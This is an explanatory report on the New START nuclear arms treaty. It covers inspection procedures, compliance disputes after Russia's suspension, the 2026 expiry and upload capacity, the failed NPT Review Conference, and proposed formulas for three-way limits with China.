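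The two sides could also exchange telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, for an equal number of launches on each side, up to five a year. The state that conducted the tests chose which ones to share. The exchange was meant to give each side some insight into the other's missiles, and no limit in New START depended on it. A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, agreed on how many launches the exchange would cover each year and handled compliance disputes.

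### One inspection, from notice to count

Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with missiles or bombers in service. The other eight were Type Two inspections, at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, where inspectors checked spare missiles or confirmed that the inspected country had destroyed or converted a launcher. START I had allowed 28 inspections, but a Type One visit combined two kinds of START I inspection, so the Congressional Research Service considered the two totals roughly equivalent.

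A Type One inspection of an American or Russian missile base went as follows.

1. **Notice.** The inspecting side announced its arrival at least 32 hours ahead and named the airport but not the base. A team had up to ten members, all from a list that the other side had already reviewed.
2. **Choosing the base.** Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base. If fewer than half of its land-based missiles were there, the leader could choose another base or go home without using up an inspection.
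3. **The freeze.** Within an hour, the base had to stop moving missiles and working on their warheads. Silo doors had to stay shut.
4. **The declaration.** The hosts brought the team to the base within 24 hours and gave the leader a written list of the number of warheads on each deployed missile there.
5. **Choosing the missile.** Only then did the leader pick one missile to check. The leader could also pick one supposedly empty launcher.
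6. **Opening the silo.** The inspectors confirmed the silo's position with a satellite receiver and watched the door open from no more than 50 metres away. They could look inside any vehicle that might have been used to carry warheads in or out.
7. **The count.** The hosts removed the missile's nose section and could take it to another building to prepare it out of sight. They were allowed to cover the warheads to protect design secrets, but the covers could not disguise how many there were. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look at the covered warheads from no more than five metres away.

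If the hosts said that an object on the missile was not nuclear, they had to convince the inspectors, and could use a neutron detector to do so. The inspectors could also search the preparation area for warheads that had been removed while out of their sight. Both sides signed a report in English and Russian that recorded any unresolved doubts.

The hosts had to declare every missile's load before they knew which one the team would pick. If one missile in ten carried undeclared warheads, and inspectors chose ten missiles at random in a year, they would have about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one such missile. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Inspections were good at deterring widespread cheating but much weaker against a few extra warheads. Inspectors never counted the whole force, so the total of 1,550 or less was always each country's own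 declaration.

Other visits, called exhibitions, let one side show the other a new or altered weapon. Russia displayed its RS-24 mobile missile in March 2011, the first time American officials had been able to see it, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012).

### The record up to 2023

By April 2020, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The inspection figure matches full use of the quota. At 18 visits a year each, they would have made 324 from 2011 to 2019, and four more took place in early 2020 before the pandemic stopped them. Inspections therefore continued at the maximum rate through Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, even though an anonymous Russian defence official threatened that March to halt them.

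Inspections stopped at 328. Russia last announced an inspection on 25 February 2020, according to the State Department (2023), and it refused an American one in August 2022. Notifications continued until 2023, when Russia stopped sending them on 28 February and the United States on 1 June. At the average rate up to 2020, the total number of notifications would have reached roughly 26,000 by the time Russia stopped.

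Russia justified its refusal of inspections in August 2022 partly by saying that travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. Washington replied that it had been ready to receive them since June. The Federation of American Scientists' *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* describes how Russia used a clause that let a state temporarily exempt a facility, and applied it to all its facilities at once. The negotiators had intended the clause for rare cases such as a natural disaster at a base.

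### What Washington could establish without inspectors

The Senate made an annual report on Russian compliance a condition of approving New START. In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections. It made a weaker finding on the warhead limit, calling Russia's compliance a concern. It could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 throughout 2022, but thought Russia was probably within it by the end of the year. The department judged that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

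Russia had also stopped sharing data by the time the State Department issued its report on 2024, *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits. But it said Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. It called this a serious compliance concern, though not a threat to US national security. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would keep to the limits but declined to discuss US doubts about its compliance.

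The uncertainty was almost entirely about warheads, since satellites cannot detect how many are under a missile's nose cone. Without Russian data, the department had no declared total to start from and no list of warheads at each base. It also no longer received notice when missiles went into or came out of their launchers.

A small excess was plausible because Russia's last declared total, in September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, and had risen by 75 in the previous six months. A single missile with several warheads returning from maintenance could have put Russia over the limit unless another missile left service at the same time. Such an excess would have broken the treaty, but it would be weak evidence of a plan to expand the force.

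Some critics think the official judgements were too generous. In *Next Steps in Arms Control* (2025), Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, criticised "implausibly confident proclamations" and argued that they delayed a stronger American response. The evidence behind the department's high confidence is in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot check it. The confidence is more plausible for large changes than for small ones, because adding hundreds of warheads would mean work on many missiles at several bases, which American intelligence would be more likely to detect.

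Inspections would have reduced uncertainty about the number of Russian warheads, but the State Department acknowledged that even if inspections, data exchanges and notifications had resumed, it would not have known the exact number in 2024.

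## What is lost when the limits end

In arms control, predictability means that a government can forecast a rival's forces several years ahead with enough confidence to plan its own. New START provided it by limiting how many warheads each side could deploy, and through data and inspections that indicated how many each side had deployed. Dmitry Medvedev, who signed the treaty for Russia, said in January 2026 that it had "provided the necessary predictability", according to Devyatkin's *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START* (2026). The data stopped in 2023 and the limits ended in February 2026.

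The Federation of American Scientists and Jennifer Knox of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, both think the expiry is dangerous. Their argument has four premises.

1. The United States and Russia can each add hundreds of warheads to existing missiles and bombers within months.
2. Without limits or data, each will plan for the largest force the other could field.
3. Other nuclear-armed states will respond to American and Russian increases with their own.
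4. The staff and routines that made earlier treaties possible will decay, so a new treaty will be harder to reach.

### How many warheads each side could add

In January 2026, Knox estimated how many strategic warheads each side had deployed, how many it could deploy at most on its existing missiles and bombers, and how long the increase would take.

| | Deployed | Maximum | Increase | Time needed |
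|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bombers | 300 | 780 | 480 | Weeks |
| US submarines | 970 | 1,920 | 950 | About six months |
| US land-based missiles | 400 | 800 | 400 | Several years |
| **US total** | **1,670** | **3,500** | **1,830** | |
| Russian bombers | 200 | 586 | 386 | Weeks |
| Russian submarines | 640 | 992 | 352 | Months |
| Russian land-based missiles | 878 | 1,254 | 376 | Years |
| **Russian total** | **1,718** | **2,832** | **1,114** | |

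Bombers are the quickest to arm, but New START's expiry made little legal difference to them. The treaty's counting rule already allowed the United States to move its other 480 bomber weapons from a depot in New Mexico to the bomber bases at any time. The weapons would still have to be loaded onto the aircraft, which the United States has not done routinely since 1992. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that loading them would expose them to accidents and terrorist attacks.

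Submarines have to return to port in rotation to take on more warheads. The Federation estimates that the United States could in theory add 800 to 900 warheads but would realistically add 400 to 500, because a full load reduces flexibility. If every missile carried eight warheads, a president could not order a strike with fewer than eight. The United States could also reopen the four tubes it disabled on each submarine, which would make room for 56 more missiles. Congress provided $62 million for this work from March 2026, but the Federation expects it to face opposition within the government and take months, if not years.

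Land-based missiles take longest because the Air Force is short of workers and equipment for the job. Knox also considers this option the most dangerous, because it would give an enemy more reason to strike first and put more pressure on a president to launch on warning.

Neither country is likely to reach these maximum figures. Knox's American total of 3,500 would use every strategic warhead in the stockpile, leaving no reserve, and the United States plans to retire several hundred stored warheads before 2030. The Russian maximum requires 1,114 warheads from storage, but Kristensen and colleagues now estimate that Russia has only about 810 strategic warheads there, so it could increase its deployed force by about 45 per cent, to 2,600. Their article also repeats an older figure of up to 60 per cent, which would require Russia to build new warheads or bring back retired ones.

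More realistically, the United States could add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines and up to 480 weapons at its bomber bases in the first year, enlarging its deployed force by more than half. New START would have blocked only about 300 of those warheads, because it did not count bomber weapons and the United States was 131 warheads below the limit at its last published count, on 1 March 2023. The treaty constrained Russia's missiles more tightly. Russia's last declared total was just below the limit, so it had no room for the 200 to 300 warheads the Federation of American Scientists thinks it could add to its submarines or the 400 it could add to its land-based missiles.

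For the next several years, any rapid growth would have to come from uploading, which means putting more warheads on existing missiles and bombers, because both countries' new missiles are late. The American Sentinel is at least four years behind schedule and about 81 per cent over its projected cost, and Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years late, according to Kristensen and Korda.

### Planning for the worst

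Both governments designed their modernisation programmes assuming that neither would exceed New START's limits. In 2021, a Russian planner could expect to face no more than 1,550 American warheads, as the treaty counted them, until 2026. That planner now has to consider up to 3,500.

In early 2023, while New START was still in force, the new chair of the House Armed Services Committee argued that the US military "needs to assume Russia has or will be breaching New START caps". The Federation of American Scientists pointed out at the time that the State Department had just judged that Russia was probably below the warhead limit. Inspections had stopped nearly three years earlier. This suggests that losing information can lead to worst-case estimates even while limits remain.

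Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty*, writes that Russia's strategic forces could exceed the Federation's estimate by as many as 2,000 warheads, which is more than New START's entire warhead limit. The State Department's finding of no large-scale Russian activity above the limits in 2024 is strong evidence against an excess that large.

High estimates of a rival's forces do not always lead a government to build more weapons. In 2012 the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence concluded that even if Russia went far beyond the treaty's limits, this would have "little to no effect" on America's ability to strike back, because American submarines at sea would survive. The Biden administration warned in June 2024 that it might need a larger deployed force in the coming years, but its guidance that year did not order one. The evidence for the second premise is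 therefore good on estimates but weaker on decisions to build.

### Other arsenals and the people who run arms control

Other states were already enlarging their arsenals while New START was in force. Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads in 2021, and China's build-up was under way by then. Kristensen and colleagues link recent British, French and American decisions to expand to Russia's modernisation and its nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. The treaty's expiry cannot have caused increases that came before it, and its limits did not prevent them.

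The end of the limits could still affect whether China negotiates. China says the two largest arsenals must shrink before it joins talks on reductions. The Federation argues that American and Russian increases would make it harder to change China's mind. That is plausible, but the argument is more directly about China's willingness to negotiate than about how many warheads it builds.

Expertise is also declining, and the decline started before 2026. The two countries had exchanged 25,017 notifications by the time Russia suspended the treaty, according to Kristensen and colleagues, and their experts were supposed to meet twice a year to settle disputes. An American inspector who last visited a Russian base in early 2020 has been away from that work for more than six years. The Federation reports funding cuts at the State Department, the government's nuclear non-proliferation office and the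 Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which leave fewer people to negotiate or check a successor treaty. A government could restore the numerical limits with a single announcement, but it would need years to train new inspectors and negotiators.

### Article VI and the 2026 Review Conference

New START also supported the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and the promise of disarmament in Article VI. Until February, the United States and Russia could point to their own treaties as evidence that they were keeping that promise.

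The parties review the Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years. The 2026 conference met for four weeks in New York and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward for adoption because he saw no consensus. The main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on keeping. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Iran rejected the sentence and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

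Regional disputes had also blocked agreement in 2015 (over the Middle East) and 2022 (over a Russian-occupied nuclear plant in Ukraine). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that the conferences should stop focusing on such issues. The 2015 conference failed while New START was working normally, so having a treaty in force would probably not have led to agreement at the 11th.

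The expiry affected the argument over disarmament. The American delegate concentrated on China's build-up and proposed multilateral talks. China's delegate, Sun Xiaobo, replied that the proposal was an attempt to shift America's "special and primary responsibilities" onto others. Russia and China urged Washington to consider Putin's offer to keep the limits for another year.

An early draft called on the United States and Russia to begin negotiating a successor to New START. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the final draft instead asked for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control discussions. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments. However, the many supporters of the nuclear test ban defeated an American attempt to delete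 support for it. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), even this draft significantly weakened earlier commitments, so adopting it would not have repaired the bargain.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume others would keep their obligations if they neglected their own. BASIC's *Broken Promises on Disarmament* argues that this perceived imbalance erodes the Non-Proliferation Treaty's authority more than any single crisis. So far the treaty has lost standing, but all its legal obligations remain in force. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, while the American and Russian arsenals were shrinking, so disarmament by the largest powers is not enough to stop a determined state. It may still influence how willing other states are to support inspections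 and sanctions.

### The case for letting the limits go

Knox, who wanted to keep the limits, concedes that no higher authority could have enforced them. Either country could have left New START with three months' notice, and she argues that both stayed within its limits because they benefited. If she is right, they could continue to observe the limits without a treaty. But the expiry removed the notice period, which gave each country three months to respond if the other decided to leave.

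Opponents of New START say the United States was right to let it end. One of their main arguments is that Russia had already stopped carrying out the treaty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that the United States could choose "to bind itself unilaterally" or find a new approach. Schneider, a former Pentagon official now at the National Institute for Public Policy, objects that Putin's offer included no inspections, so Russia could cheat at little risk while the United States kept its word. He cites a bipartisan commission on US nuclear posture, created by Congress in 2022, which found that Russia had violated or failed to comply with nearly every major arms control agreement with the United States in the past 20 years.

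Critics also object to the treaty's terms. Russia was already below the limits on deployed warheads and delivery vehicles when New START took effect in 2011, so only the United States had to reduce its deployed forces to meet them. Schneider quotes the Russian arms control expert Alexei Arbatov, who called it "essentially a treaty on limiting the American strategic forces". The treaty also left out all of China's weapons and Russia's shorter-range ones, which Russia is modernising, according to Gebara's (2026) testimony to Congress for the US Air Force. Thomas DiNanno of the State Department told a conference in Geneva that the treaty's limits were "no longer relevant in 2026".

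The most important argument is that the United States needs to deter Russia and China together. The commission concluded in 2023 that facing two nuclear peers requires an American force "either larger in size, different in composition, or both". It recommended preparing to deploy more warheads, including several on each land-based missile, and expanding the factories that make them. The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* proposes about 2,400 deployed warheads in the near term, though it adds that the types of weapon matter as much as the number. Schneider endorses a total of 4,625 by 2050, including shorter-range weapons, and says the United States probably needs about that many now.

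Uploading would also be cheap. Schneider cites a 2020 Congressional Budget Office estimate that increasing US strategic forces to 3,500 warheads would cost $100 million. The hundreds of billions of dollars in extra spending that Knox warns of would go toward building new warheads and delivery vehicles once the reserves run out.

How many warheads the United States needs depends on what they are for. If they only have to survive an attack and retaliate, the 2012 study suggests that a Russian build-up does not require an American one. If they must also be able to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces, each new Chinese silo is another target. Aiming one warhead at each of China's 320 or so new silos would use about a fifth of New START's limit. This is a serious reason to reconsider the limit, but it does not show that the United States had to abandon it in February 2026, when nearly all of China's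 warheads were still in storage.

Some of the supporting claims are weaker. Schneider treats President Trump's remark that China would be "equal" in five years as a revised intelligence assessment, but the Pentagon's report two months later did not adopt that estimate. The US Strategic Command predicted in 2020 that Russia's shorter-range arsenal would grow significantly, but Kristensen and colleagues find that it has not. The argument about Russian cheating is also limited, because a one-year political pledge would have let the United States resume uploading whenever it found evidence of a large violation. The risk lay mainly in small violations that American intelligence could miss.

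The opponents have persuaded the administration but not the public. Devyatkin reports that in a January 2026 poll released by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, 85 per cent of Trump's voters said he should accept Russia's offer.

### Deployed forces since February 2026

Neither country is publicly known to have carried out a large upload. Semafor reported in February that the US Navy was loading more missiles onto some submarines, which is the only specific change in public reporting. After New START expired, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, publicly rejected Putin's offer and called the treaty a "bad deal".

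In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) described the reported six-month understanding as a handshake deal to do nothing drastic. If it existed, it ran out in August. At the end of October, Balzer (2026) was still arguing in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that the administration "would be right to upload warheads". This suggests that the administration had not yet done so on the scale that supporters of uploading wanted.

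Outside estimates cannot establish how the end of the limits has affected deployments. Kristensen and colleagues' 2026 estimates show no change in deployed American warheads and an increase of 78 in Russian ones, mostly because of a reassessment. Both estimates were made too soon after the expiry to show its effects. Analysts could also miss several hundred extra warheads on submarines, since neither government now publishes totals.

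Russia has continued to test new weapons. On 12 May it announced a successful flight of its Sarmat heavy land-based missile, the first known success since April 2022. In December, Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) called on the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to freeze the size of their forces and pledge not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers.

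### What the loss means for rules on newer technologies

Nuclear treaties gave later negotiators a model for counting, notification and inspection, and a place to train people in those methods. The model survives in the treaty texts and the record of how they worked, but the training ends when inspections and meetings stop.

Some monitoring skills already have other uses. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that states check each other's silos, submarine tubes and bombers with national and commercial satellites instead of inspectors, a method it calls cooperative technical means. In May 2026 it also published a report that used satellite images to track the growth of AI data centres. Satellites can show a large building or a silo, but they cannot count the warheads on a missile or reveal what a data centre is computing.

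At the Review Conference, governments were more willing to discuss emerging technologies than to commit to rules on them. An early draft referred to keeping human control over nuclear weapons and to reducing the risks that emerging technologies pose to command systems. The final draft dropped both references and the call for a New START successor, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It also expanded the language on crisis communications and on discussing the risks and benefits of new technologies.

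The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons is the strongest evidence against a close connection between the older treaties and rules on new technologies. It came more than a year after Russia had suspended New START, which China had never joined. Rules on new technologies can therefore advance while older treaties are failing, at least when they are short political statements that need no inspections. An agreement with numerical limits and inspections would depend much more on the expertise that the United States and Russia are now losing. Its negotiators would also have to explain why it should last longer than New START, whose inspections ended after nine years.

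## Setting limits for three unequal arsenals

In arms control, parity means that each side accepts the same ceiling on the weapons a treaty counts. SALT I was the first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit long-range weapons. It let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers, partly because the United States was ahead in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. Congress disliked this and in 1972 urged the president to seek a treaty that would not leave the United States with lower levels than the Soviet Union. Every later treaty between the two countries on long-range weapons set equal limits.

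Equal ceilings suited the United States and Russia because their arsenals were similar in size, so the limits required about the same of each. The two countries could also ignore everyone else's weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Three-Competitor Future* explains that American planners treated China as a "lesser included case", meaning that a force large enough to deter Russia would also deter China. That assumption is harder to defend now that the Pentagon expects China's stockpile to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.

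### Why parity breaks down with three

Suppose the United States and Russia each insist on having at least as many warheads as the other two countries combined. Let U, R and C be the numbers of American, Russian and Chinese warheads.

U ≥ R + C and R ≥ U + C.

Adding these gives U + R ≥ U + R + 2C, so C ≤ 0.

The United States and Russia can both have what they want, a stockpile as large as the other two countries' combined, only if China has no nuclear weapons. In January 2026 Russia's 4,400 warheads exceeded the American and Chinese total of 4,320. The United States would need 5,020 to match Russia and China together. Russia would then need 5,640, the United States 6,260, and so on indefinitely.

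Neither government has officially adopted this standard. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined to deter them. Supporters of a larger American force usually argue only that it must be able to strike the important targets in both countries. This leads to a milder version of the same problem, because each new Chinese silo raises the number of warheads American planners want, and Russia cannot assume that warheads added because of China will never be aimed at Russia.

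Equal ceilings for all three would avoid the contradiction, but each country would be limited to half as many warheads as the other two combined. A government could accept that if it did not expect the other two to act together, but many American planners expect Russia and China to do so.

### Possible formulas and the 2026 numbers

The table applies several formulas to the three arsenals. The stockpile rows use SIPRI's estimates for January 2026. The last row uses figures from *The 700 Club* (2026) by Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar.

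| Formula | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 deployed warheads each, by New START's rules | Under the limit at the last count | One below the limit at the last count | Could add about 1,500 |
| Equal stockpiles of 620 | Cuts 83% | Cuts 86% | No change |
| Equal stockpiles of 1,000 | Cuts 73% | Cuts 77% | Grows 61% |
| Stockpiles in the ratio 5:5:3, with the United States at 3,700 | No change | Cuts 16% | Grows to 2,220 |
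| Freeze on stockpiles | No change | No change | Gives up about 380 warheads projected by 2030 |
| 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | 659 (2022) | 540 (2022) | About 492 (2025) |

An equal ceiling of 1,550 warheads would be about two and a half times China's whole stockpile. Even at the fastest growth the Pentagon has projected, China would not reach that limit until about 2035. Under New START's counting rule, which ignored stored warheads, China would declare about 34 warheads, or a little over 50 if its roughly 20 nuclear-capable H-6N bombers also counted. An equal ceiling low enough to restrain China would require the United States and Russia to give up most of their weapons.

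**Fixed ratios.** The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure but accepted 60 per cent after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Japan also had little hope of winning an unlimited building race against the American economy. The limits lasted 14 years, but the treaty did not limit total cruiser tonnage, and the navies went on competing in cruisers. Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

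The naval treaty shows that a state will sometimes accept a smaller share if it gets something else in return. But the ratio of American, Russian and Chinese stockpiles today is roughly 6:7:1, far less favourable to China than 5:5:3 was to Japan, and China's industry is much better placed than Japan's was to sustain an arms race. Warships were also easier to count than warheads are.

A freeze would hold each country at its present total, so none would have to dismantle any warheads. The Polish defence site Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* objects that this would make the present ratio permanent, and that parity would require American and Russian cuts which neither government is considering. The Atlantic Council's *Toward Trilateral Arms Control* (2021) suggested making American and Russian reductions conditional on a Chinese freeze, which would at least move the ratio in China's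 favour. With China at 620 warheads, a ratio of 5:5:1 would require the United States to cut 600 warheads and Russia 1,300, leaving each with 3,100.

**A cap on total stockpiles.** Any freeze or ratio based on stockpiles has to cover stored warheads, because most of China's arsenal is in storage. No treaty has verified stored warheads, and Lewis writes that checking them would require inspections beyond any that China has accepted. The Carnegie Endowment (2021), a US think tank, proposed a warhead limit for only the United States and Russia, and a treaty on missile launchers and bombers for all three countries.

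Lewis proposes that each president promise to keep no more than 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, New START's old limit, as long as the other two do the same. All three countries are already below that limit. Governments can count most of these weapons by satellite, so the pledge would need no inspectors, only a list from each government of the systems covered. As a partial precedent, Lewis cites the Obama administration's suggestion in late 2009, when START I was about to expire, that the United States and Russia promise to stay within the old ceilings without a new treaty. Russia declined, partly because its law allowed inspectors in only under a ratified treaty. That objection would not apply to a pledge without inspections.

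Lewis admits that the rules do not fit China well. The Pentagon estimates that China has 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles, and a satellite image of a closed silo does not show whether it is loaded. If every launcher were loaded, China would have about 642 deployed missiles and bombers, still under the limit. The rules also probably would not count the H-6N, a medium-range aircraft that carries a ballistic missile, as a heavy bomber. New START defined a heavy bomber as one with a range above 8,000 kilometres or one equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

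The United States could reach this limit before China. If the Navy reopened and loaded all 56 disabled submarine tubes, the 2022 American total would rise from 659 to 715. In a 2025 forecast that Schneider cites, the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have 700 intercontinental and 132 submarine missiles by 2035. The cap would not stop China from putting more warheads on each missile, and 700 missiles with three warheads each would carry 2,100. Lewis presents the cap as a way to gain time for talks, and for that purpose it is the most practical of these formulas. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, China could accept a voluntary cap, but the cap could become unstable without formal verification.

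**A cap on medium-range missiles.** Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 775 launchers for land-based missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, of which 475 are for missiles able to reach the continental United States. The other 300 or so are for regional missiles, which have only about 100 nuclear warheads assigned to them. Many of these missiles can also carry conventional warheads, which China relies on to threaten American bases and ships in a war over Taiwan. A cap would therefore deprive China of much of its conventional strength while affecting few of its nuclear warheads.

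### China's conditions

The Chinese government white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) is the fullest recent statement of the Chinese position. It calls on the countries with the largest arsenals to make "drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. It says all the nuclear-weapon states should join multilateral disarmament talks "when conditions are ripe". It does not specify how large the cuts should be or how to judge when conditions are ripe.

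Chinese diplomats repeated the position throughout 2026. The day New START expired, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China would not take part in disarmament negotiations "at this stage". On 23 February Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that expecting China to join three-way talks was not "fair, reasonable or realistic". On 16 October another ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, called the demand unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

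China's argument from size is fair for today's arsenals but applies less well to future ones, because China asks the other two to cut without offering any limit on its own growth in the meantime. In the white paper, China promises to keep its forces at the minimum level its security requires, but Kristensen and colleagues point out that it has never defined that minimum. In *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands* (Newsweek), Feng (2026) argues that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat to end it, to extract concessions from Washington.

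#### No first use

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it wants the other recognised nuclear-weapon states to promise the same. It sent them a draft treaty in January 1994. That year China and Russia made the pledge to each other. In July 2024 China again proposed a treaty or, failing that, a joint political statement.

A mutual no-first-use pledge would require no arms cuts or inspections. The European Council on Foreign Relations reports that critics consider such a pledge unenforceable and potentially counterproductive. The same missile can be used for a first strike or for retaliation, so inspectors could not confirm that a state would keep its word. The United States promises to defend allies such as Japan, South Korea and the NATO members, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Ruling out first use could make that promise less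 convincing against a large conventional attack, and might lead some allies to want nuclear weapons of their own. The Biden administration considered no first use in its 2022 review of nuclear policy and rejected it.

China's own pledge is also open to doubt. Chinese officials have said privately that China might use nuclear weapons if a conventional attack struck its nuclear forces, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The Pentagon thinks Beijing would probably consider first use if defeat over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's rule. Kristensen and colleagues still find little evidence that the government has departed from its policy. China's practice of keeping warheads apart from missiles is consistent with that policy, since a state planning a surprise attack would want them mounted. That evidence will weaken if China keeps more of its missiles armed and ready.

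#### Missile defence

The white paper objects to Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defence system, which would include interceptors in space. It urges the United States, which it calls "a certain country", to stop developing global missile defences and placing intermediate-range missiles in Asia and Europe.

Missile defence worries countries with small arsenals more than those with large ones. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China's intercontinental missiles can deliver somewhat more than 400 warheads. Russia's missiles carry nearly 1,600. If one warhead in ten survived an American first strike, China would have about 40 left and Russia about 160. A defence able to stop 40 warheads would eliminate China's retaliation but only a quarter of Russia's. The one-in-ten rate is hypothetical, but any rate that applied to both countries would leave China with about a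 quarter as many warheads as Russia. China can respond by building more warheads, so American defences give it a reason to expand the arsenal that Washington wants to limit.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) defends Golden Dome, dismissing the idea of "destabilizing" missile defences as a dated Cold War notion and arguing that Americans need protection from Russian and Chinese nuclear threats. Timing also weakens the Chinese complaint. Trump ordered the system in January 2025, more than three years after researchers found China's new silo fields, so it cannot have caused that expansion. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 could have contributed to it.

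Underlying this dispute is China's demand that the United States accept mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither country can fully prevent the other from retaliating. China has long wanted this, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump and Xi Take a First Step Toward Better Relations*. The Atlantic Council listed it among the possible incentives for China to negotiate, along with limits on American and Russian weapons and recognition as a nuclear superpower. The United States could declare that it accepts mutual vulnerability without giving up any weapons, but China would have little reason to believe it while the United States was building a defence meant to stop Chinese missiles. The Carnegie Endowment proposed a three-way treaty banning missile defences in space, which would now require Washington to give up a central part of Golden Dome.

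### The American proposal and Russia's demand

In Geneva on 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno of the US State Department called for a "new architecture" and said that the next era of arms control would "require the participation of more than just Russia", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends*. He complained that China's arsenal had no limits, declarations or transparency. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said two days earlier that arms control was impossible without China.

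On 23 February a senior State Department official told reporters in Geneva that American diplomats had met the Russian delegation that day and would meet the Chinese the next, after "preparatory" meetings with both in Washington. The official called talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council "the next logical, natural step" but said Washington would accept other formats, TRT World reported. The official discussed who should negotiate but did not propose a number, a ratio or a way of counting, so China had no specific offer to answer.

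Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, gave the main reason for urgency that same day when he told the conference that China might reach parity "within the next four or five years". If he meant total stockpiles, China would have to add about 600 warheads a year for five years, six times its fastest recent pace. If he meant New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, China would have to build about 190 a year and deploy its entire stockpile. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the current expansion will bring parity with the American arsenal, but Schneider cites a forecast by the analyst Richard Fisher of more than 6,000 Chinese warheads by 2035.

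Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association agreed in February that China should take part, but said there was "no indication" that Trump's team had proposed talks to Beijing since returning to office. The meetings in Geneva partly addressed that criticism. A more lasting criticism is that Washington gave up the chance to keep limits on Russia while it waited for China, and now neither country's arsenal is limited.

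Russian officials have asked for Britain and France to join any multilateral talks, the European Council on Foreign Relations reports. Both are American allies, and together they have roughly 500 warheads. If Russia insisted on matching the United States, Britain and France combined, it would need about 500 more warheads than the United States. The United States would need 620 more than Russia if it insisted on matching Russia and China combined. The two demands could not both be met, which is the same contradiction that arises in three-way parity.

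Britain and France resist for much the same reason as China, which is that their arsenals are small. They also fear that Washington might make concessions on Ukraine to get an agreement with Moscow. The European Council on Foreign Relations nevertheless argues that they should join modest measures such as launch notices, crisis centres and a cap on launchers, because this would require little of them and might help persuade China.

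### The Shenzhen declaration

Xi, Putin and Trump met for about 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. Their joint text, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. Three cover UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The fourth reaffirms that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and commits the three countries to a dialogue on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

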